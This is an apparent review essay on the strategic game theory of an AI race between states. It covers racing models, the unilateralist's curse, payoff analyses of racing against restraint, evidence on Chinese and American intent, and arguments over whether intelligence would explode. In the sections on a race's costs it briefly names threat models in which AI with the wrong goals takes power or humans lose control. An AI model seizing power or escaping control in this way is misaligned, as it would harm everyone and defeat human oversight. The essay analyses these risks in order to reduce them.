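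Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that luck plays little part, because developers are tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether publicity makes a race safer. When states learn about each other's capabilities, some find that they are too far apart to compete, and they relax. Others find that they are almost level and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, so public information is then safer than private information. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information became the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. The warning about publicity in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to the last stretch of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done and luck matters less.

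The atomic bomb fits this pattern fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the work would take. Funding rose steeply, and the project later carried out its first test despite lingering fear that it would ignite the atmosphere.

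Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But like their space race example, this one mostly shows states building faster and provides little evidence about how much safety they gave up. It therefore supports the model's account of fear better than its account of accidents.

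One extension of the model may fit AI better than the basic version does. In it, the loser also runs dangerous tests, so its carelessness adds to the risk. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own. AI companies all train and release powerful systems while they compete, so the danger is unlikely to come only from whichever finishes first.

### No time to pause, no room for a slower system

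The models represent safety as a single number. Bostrom gave a more concrete account of two ways a close race could reduce safety, which Vold and Harris repeat.

A developer may have to pause when its system is nearly complete, because some methods of control might depend on the details of the finished system and so could not be installed earlier. If that work took six months and the nearest rival was three months behind, a careful developer would lose its lead to a competitor that skipped the work.

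Safety measures may also make the system itself perform worse. A safe version might run at half the speed of an unsafe one, or lack some of its abilities. A developer with a long lead could accept this handicap, at least until it found a better method, but in a close race the handicap could make it lose.

Competition has led companies to accept more danger before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how Ford, under pressure from imported cars, designed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to match a fuel-efficient Airbus, and inadequate testing and pilot training contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. These are selected examples, and many competing companies make safe products, partly because courts, regulators and customers punish those that do not.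 That pressure would be much weaker against a danger that nobody had seen before, and nobody could apply it after a disaster that killed everyone.

### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

An enmity of 1 may be less extreme than it sounds, even if the disaster in question is human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders could accept a risk of extinction for reasons that seem rational to them. They imagine military leaders who believe that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that without such weapons they would have a 99% chance of losing a war. If the leaders see the war as a struggle for their country's existence, they may accept the 10% risk.

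The choice depends on how bad the leaders think defeat would be. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 100 and that the weapons would guarantee victory if they stayed under control. The expected loss from using them is then 10, and going without them is worse if defeat counts as more than about 10.1, roughly a tenth as bad as extinction. By a simple count of lives, a defeat that killed all 100 million people in a country would be little more than 1% as bad as the deaths of 8 billion. The gamble therefore makes sense only to leaders who care far more about their own country than about everyone else, as many do. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even".

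The other side can reason the same way. If two states each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%, and they may both end up without an advantage. Rendall and colleagues compare such a race to Russian roulette played with the whole world, and think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

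In the two-team model, fear of a worse disaster makes the teams more cautious. If both teams in the first example valued a disaster at −1 instead of 0, the leader's safety would double from 0.4 to 0.8, because the laggard would lose more by gambling. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a state would do better not to race at all.

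*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the winner takes everything but a catastrophe hits winner and loser alike. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect whether each side prefers moving first to waiting. This reasoning is persuasive if the rival would soon launch an equally dangerous system anyway, since holding back would then prevent nothing. It is much weaker if the rival is more careful or would slow down too. A developer's choice can therefore depend as much on what it expects its rival to do as on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

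### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could also cause a disaster without any enmity between them. Suppose that ten developers each have an unsafe system. All ten want what is best for humanity, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its system safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases an unsafe system is about 40%. With twenty developers, it would be about 64%.

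Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic member then decides for all of them, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that this member is badly wrong. If *N* members each have an independent probability *p* of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten developers who each have a 5% chance of error, that is about 40%. If all ten relied on the same safety test, and it misled either all of them or none, the chance would be only 5%.

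Fear of a rival can combine with the unilateralist's curse. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

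Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act without the others' agreement should be more reluctant to do so. They could share their evidence, or consider what it would mean if everyone else had looked at the question and decided against acting. In one example, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people are able to act, each should wait until the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This caution does little harm in a group of well-meaning scientists, but a developer in a race may lose if it waits for others to agree.

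In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can reasonably pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. He thinks the curse is most serious for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

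### What the models leave out

In all these racing models, a team that falls behind can respond only by working less safely. Real states could also steal a rival's research, sabotage its computers or bomb them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two sooner. These possibilities weaken the reassuring result that a large lead makes the race safe, because a leader whose secrets can be stolen has a smaller lead than it thinks, and a lead that looks unbeatable might provoke an attack.

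In the models above by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel and their co-authors, competitors also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Real competitors can watch each other for years and change course. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a longer race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

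In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two firms could do this without a binding agreement. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both grows as the more advanced firm moves further past the safe level. Equally advanced firms can both pause if they are only slightly past that level, but they race once they are far enough past it. Constant racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

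Secrecy can calm competitors who choose only once, but it has a different effect when they choose repeatedly. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Fudenberg and Koh shows that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Competitors who are trying to slow down together need to see whether the other side is keeping its word.

Finally, the basic model assumes that every precaution slows development. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want an AI system that follows instructions and does not delete their files. If precautions slowed development only half as much, the leader in the first example could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. The benefit depends on the precaution. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that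 users notice, but much less reason to spend months checking whether a system that seems to work well would turn against people once it had the power to do so.

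## Whether racing is in a state's own interest

An AI race can be worth joining for each state even if it makes AI more dangerous for everyone. Many American supporters of a race accept that it would be dangerous but argue that losing it to China would be worse. Several philosophers and game theorists reply that racing is a bad policy even for a government that cares only about its own country.

### The case for racing

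Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this passage as the essence of the case and note that the essay has reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

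Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would protect the United States from its own AI. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to do extra work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The racing models described above support the claim about alignment, since a leader in those models can take more precautions when its lead is longer. Rendall and colleagues doubt the claim about the safety regime. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking it, and then either accept American terms or have its government fall without more harm to Americans than they could bear. The United States would also have to want a safety regime.

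Anthropic's Dario Amodei took a similar position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed (both quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). His call for a slowdown in 2026 is compatible with this, because a country can want to move more slowly and still stay ahead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024 and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

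Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing if the wish to reach AGI before others is what mainly drives its decisions about AI. They find four assumptions behind the case for doing so:

- AGI, or something similarly powerful, is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
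- Some other state is already racing or probably will.

A decisive advantage would end the race. If no country could gain one, a country that fell behind could keep developing AI and catch up, just as a country with a smaller economy can keep growing.

Supporters also give three arguments for speed itself. If people used AGI well, it could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so getting it earlier would be better. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to help with the work, so slower development might not improve safety much. Finally, an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one.

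### Why the danger alone does not settle the matter

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing ("defecting") whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. The paper then revises the payoffs in three steps. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

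| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the supporters' view, a state gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. Counting the risks lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, but racing still gives the state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. A government could therefore accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers and still race.

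They later doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the others, and so reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. A state that is certain its rival will hold back is then indifferent between racing and holding back. But if it has the slightest doubt, it should still race, because racing is better against a rival that races and no worse against one that does not. Holding back becomes the better reply to a cautious rival only in their last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5. The higher figure reflects what states could gain from cooperation, such as sharing safety research or agreeing on tests for dangerous systems. In this form, their case against racing therefore depends on the prospects for such cooperation.

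The same result may follow without any bonus for cooperation. If racing is dangerous because developers hurry, some of the danger exists even when only one state hurries, so the payoff of 4 for racing alone should fall along with the payoff for mutual racing. Once it falls below 3, the payoff for mutual restraint, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

The payoff for mutual racing could also be below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. The game would then resemble chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A state would do best to give way to a rival that raced. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned like this about the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than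 to risk ending humanity. But giving way would not remove the danger if the rival might lose control of its own AI, so the payoff for holding back alone would have to be lower too.

### What a race could cost the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower their estimate of a race's payoff mainly because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. An AI system with the wrong goals could take power. People could use an obedient system to dominate everyone else. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Disruptions could accumulate until society collapsed, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040. People could also gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, because competitors who did so got ahead, until humans no longer controlled the institutions they lived under.

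If each of these five dangers independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving the alignment problem completely would remove only the first and leave about 19%. If racing doubled each chance to 10%, the total would be about 41%. The 5% and 10% figures are invented, and the totals would be lower if the dangers tended to occur together, as they might if very rapid progress caused them all. But the example shows why good alignment research does not answer the argument against racing. Each danger could also arise more than once. A country that avoided misuse of its first AGI could still suffer from misuse of a much more powerful system ten years later.

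Several of the remedies are slow. Legislatures take months or years to pass good laws, and governments need time to negotiate with each other. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate what its government is doing.

Racing would also make the technical remedies less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as their AI is no more capable than their safety methods can handle. Much of safety research consists of tests that reveal when a system is approaching that limit, and such tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. A faster pace would also give researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. If they would normally have twelve months, doubling the pace would leave them six.

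Supporters can reply that more capable AI would do some of this research, and do it faster. That is a reasonable hope, but in a close race governments and companies would want to use the same AI systems to build better AI and to defend themselves. Nobody knows how much work the alignment problem requires, so a state that races is betting that less will be enough.

A harder objection is that the race as a whole creates these dangers. If China would race regardless of what the United States did, Americans would face most of them even if the United States held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that American decisions affect how likely China is to race, so their argument depends on how China would respond.

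### Whether the premises for racing also condemn it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises needed to support racing also make it extremely dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so the first premise makes losing control more serious. It also makes losing control more likely, because a lead would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and researchers would then have very little time to adapt their methods of control. The premise also gives rivals a motive to attack the project before it succeeds. The few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens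 as over foreigners and could use it to stage a coup, so an American project to save democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

A state would have to avoid all three dangers (war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home) to win in any useful sense. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be only 51%.

The argument about power at home may not persuade the people who decide whether to race. Voters and legislators would lose power, but a president who expected to control the system might see the extra power as a benefit. Supporters of racing can also point out that if the winner gains a decisive advantage, losing the race is worse, even though racing is also more dangerous.

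Katzke and Futerman illustrate the second point themselves. Suppose that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. It considers all these outcomes equally bad. A government that wants to survive will build the system. But if holding back would reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government should hold back.

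They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0.

If a state thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect a payoff of 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, *q* would have to be more than a third. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

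Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. This inference depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If a government regarded domination as close to the death of the nation, so that this payoff were −50 instead of 0, *q* would have to be more than about 86%. Both states would still prefer mutual restraint, but neither would accept it without much better evidence that the other would hold back.

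### When the prize outweighs the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start without assuming which game the states are playing. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets *A*, and the other gets the smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

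The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the cost is 1, both countries accelerate and expect 5 each, less than the 6 each they would expect if both kept to the normal pace. If the cost is 4, a country that accelerated alone would expect 4.4 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is stable. A race is stable too, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears the cost either way and expects more if it also accelerates.

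Despite the study's title, its model therefore supports Katzke and Futerman if the danger is large enough compared with the prize. Abraham and colleagues treat danger and prize as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model, whereas Katzke and Futerman hold that whatever makes superintelligence decisive also makes it dangerous. If the danger in the example were always 40% of the difference between *A* and *B*, no increase in the stakes could create a prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from accelerating alone would always be only 30% of that difference. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

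Abraham and colleagues also study countries that earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. With the figures above and a cost of 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries committed to a fixed pace can cooperate only if they earn over 0.16 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they must earn over 1.4 more. Cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, but it may be hard even earlier, since a company that develops AI faster can usually sell better products sooner. The requirement is weaker if countries can detect cheating and punish it by accelerating permanently. In that case, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, countries only have to earn more at the normal pace than they would if both raced.

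### Four strategic worlds

In the RAND model, the two countries are equally strong. Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead and ask when each would do better to pause. Their answer depends on four quantities:

- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's advantage. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, so a loser gets nothing when *W* is 1.
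- The *cost of lost control*, *C*, applies to both states, and each gets −*C* in a disaster. When *W* is 1, a *C* of 0 means that disaster is no worse than defeat, and a *C* of 1 means that it is as far below defeat as victory is above it.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ (sigma), weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so if it wins, its AI causes no disaster. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing one.

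If two equal rivals both pause, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is 0.57 when *C* is 1, so racing is better, and 0.33 when *C* is 3, so pausing is better. The two options are equally good when *C* is about 1.6.

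A state whose rival is already racing needs a stronger reason to pause. Pausing would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18% and make the careless rival more likely to win. Pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

For equal rivals, these thresholds separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. When *C* is below 1.6, both states race (*pre-emption*). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (*trust*). Above 8.9, each does best by pausing whatever the other does (*safe harmony*). Safe harmony is impossible in the RAND model, where a country cannot reduce the danger once its rival has accelerated. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country still can, because it may win and build a safe system first.

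The fourth world, *subversion*, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it has a 95% chance of winning when both pause and an 82% chance when only the laggard races. The leader therefore pauses at any *C* of 0 or more, even if disaster is no worse than defeat. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, so it races when *C* is below about 3.9. Above that, both pause.

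So in this model, if the United States has a large lead, it has less reason to race than China does, and the more urgent task is to persuade China that losing control would be terrible. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead lets a state be cautious. But the model assumes the lead already exists, so it doesn't support racing to get one.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show how sensitive the results for equal rivals are:

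| | *C* at which a mutual pause becomes stable | *C* at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Less risky racing (5% risk) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and so does greater uncertainty, because a state that sprints is then less sure of winning. Lower risk makes a mutual pause harder to sustain but makes it easier to pause alone, because in the model a state that accepts less risk also moves more slowly. If racing at a 5% risk gave the same boost in speed as racing at 15%, a mutual pause would be stable only once *C* reached about 6.8.

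A state that "pauses" in this model can still win and collect the full benefit of superintelligence, so it is more like a developer that works slowly and safely than one that has stopped. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a long moratorium, during which nobody would get the benefit.

### The assumed risk and the perceived cost

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In the large 2023 survey mentioned earlier, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while typical estimates for extinction itself were about 5%. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. So 15% reasonably reflects how worried researchers are, but the model depends on how much more dangerous a racing state is than a cautious one. The researchers were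 not asked about that, and some of the danger they had in mind would presumably remain if everyone were careful. If caution left a 10% risk and racing raised it to 15%, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments may be moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity. The same year, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. Several governments then founded AI safety institutes. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed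 that developers could build it safely, and 64% of Americans agreed with a similar view in a poll.

Much of this evidence concerns how likely people think a disaster is, whereas *C* measures how bad it would be. Someone can become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about how bad it would be. A higher perceived probability would also favour a mutual pause in this model, so the evidence still helps, though less directly than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

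The bigger problem is that governments, rather than the public, choose whether to race, and the American government has moved away from caution since 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues report that his administration then tried to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of the government's AI staff, and that it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Elections may partly explain why policy doesn't reflect the public's fears. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, a party that wants to keep the presidency has reasons to prefer results within four years, even when patience would be better for the country.

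### Whether China is racing

Unless the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a state deciding whether to race needs to know what its rival is likely to do. People who argue that the United States should race usually assume that China is racing or soon will be.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. By 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

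Technology companies have done much of the promoting. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how they spread the story through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, people with industry motives have used the idea of an arms race with China to argue against regulation since the mid-2010s. OpenAI has used it to oppose restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material.

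These companies clearly stand to gain from the story, which is a good reason to check it. But it could still be true, just as an arms manufacturer can profit from a real threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think either country was racing in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China does not talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about having the most advanced models.

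Some evidence supports the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this to argue that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's ambitions are not a national strategy, and American companies have similar ambitions. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

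Publishing models freely is also weaker evidence than it looks that a country is not racing to dominate the world. A state that expected its next model to bring world domination would hardly give it away, but a country that was behind might publish its models to attract users and stop once it caught up. China could also be hiding a project, though Katzke and Futerman think that building superintelligence would need data centres so large that other countries would notice them. The public evidence shows companies in both countries racing to build better AI, but little sign that the Chinese government is racing to dominate the world with it.

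American statements are much easier to find. The US government's 2025 plan for AI had "Winning the Race" in its title. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, praised measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States leads China and will continue to. Yet his government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If it believed that the next few years would decide who ruled the world, it would probably not let its rival buy chips it could use to win.

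### How belief in a race could start one

A false American belief that China is racing could lead China to race. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a Chinese government that saw a 50% chance of American restraint would expect a payoff of 2.5 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it would hold back. If American speeches lowered its estimate to 25%, it would expect 1.25 from holding back and 1.5 from racing, so it would start to race. Americans would then see real evidence that China was racing and could conclude that they had been right from the start.

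Talk of a race can also change what China thinks is at stake. An official in Beijing who sees AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive has little reason to fear an American lead, but may reconsider after hearing American leaders say that whoever wins in AI wins everything. Actions can have the same effect. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including Taiwan.

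The missile race of the 1950s, in which the United States hurried to close a gap that did not exist, is a partial precedent. But some of the exaggeration of Soviet strength came from the Soviet Union itself, whereas most of the exaggeration about China in the AI race seems to come from Americans.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. But under their final payoffs, a state should race even without certainty if it thinks its rival is more than about 67% likely to do so. An American official who reads the evidence about China pessimistically could in good faith put the likelihood that high.

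Even that official would have other options. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's military AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These measures would offer some protection if China did race, and would probably alarm Beijing less than an American Manhattan Project. Beijing might still be alarmed, because Chinese officials could not easily tell a programme meant to defend against Chinese weapons from one meant to let the United States attack safely.

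## Whether the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world

Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Their reasoning is a chain with four links:

- AI that can do AI research speeds up the development of better AI.
- A small lead in AI therefore grows into a large one.
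- The leader turns its better AI into economic and military power.
- That power defeats every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument for rapid self-improvement. It divides the amount of skilled design effort, which Bostrom calls "optimization power", by the effort that each further improvement takes, which he calls "recalcitrance":

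rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Once AI does most of the design work, each improvement to the AI increases the design effort available for the next. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) stays low, improvements come faster and faster. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months and reaches a thousand times its original level just under a year and a half after the start. It would become infinite moments later, so the model must stop fitting reality before then.

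On how better AI could lead to power, Rendall and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. Aschenbrenner made the boldest claims. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he thought a lead of mere months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

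### Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. Its main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but they needed far more money and staff to do it, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

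Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but the rest got no faster, the whole would run only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists a shortage of computing power among the limits that other critics have proposed.

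How much the scarcity of ideas matters depends on two numbers in a model that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

The left side is the speed at which AI improves. *A* is the efficiency of AI, or how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and *k* is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.3, and AI improves faster than exponentially. If β is 1, the exponent is 0.7, and growth is slower than exponential. So ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as β is below λ.

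Ord adds a limit that earlier models left out, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Training a new model takes months, and designing the next kind of chipmaking machine could take decades. AI could shorten these times but probably not to zero. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into an exponential rate much faster than today's, and finally level off.

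Another of Thorstad's objections is weaker. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in measures such as chess Elo ratings. But Ord observes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating that opponent grow exponentially.

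*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) responds with evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible, and develops a model of when it would occur. It concludes only that the possibility "continues to demand serious attention". Thorstad's case is most convincing against growth by a factor of a thousand or more, which is what many supporters have in mind. He allows that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a military advantage might not require more than that. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic shows that the feedback loop exists, but one doubling is weak evidence that many more will follow.

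### How a lead could grow and how rivals could catch up

If AI doubles in capability every year, a country that is six months ahead of its rival has systems about 1.4 times as capable. If AI doubles in capability every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of letting AI improve itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly describes how a small American lead could compound into a much larger one.

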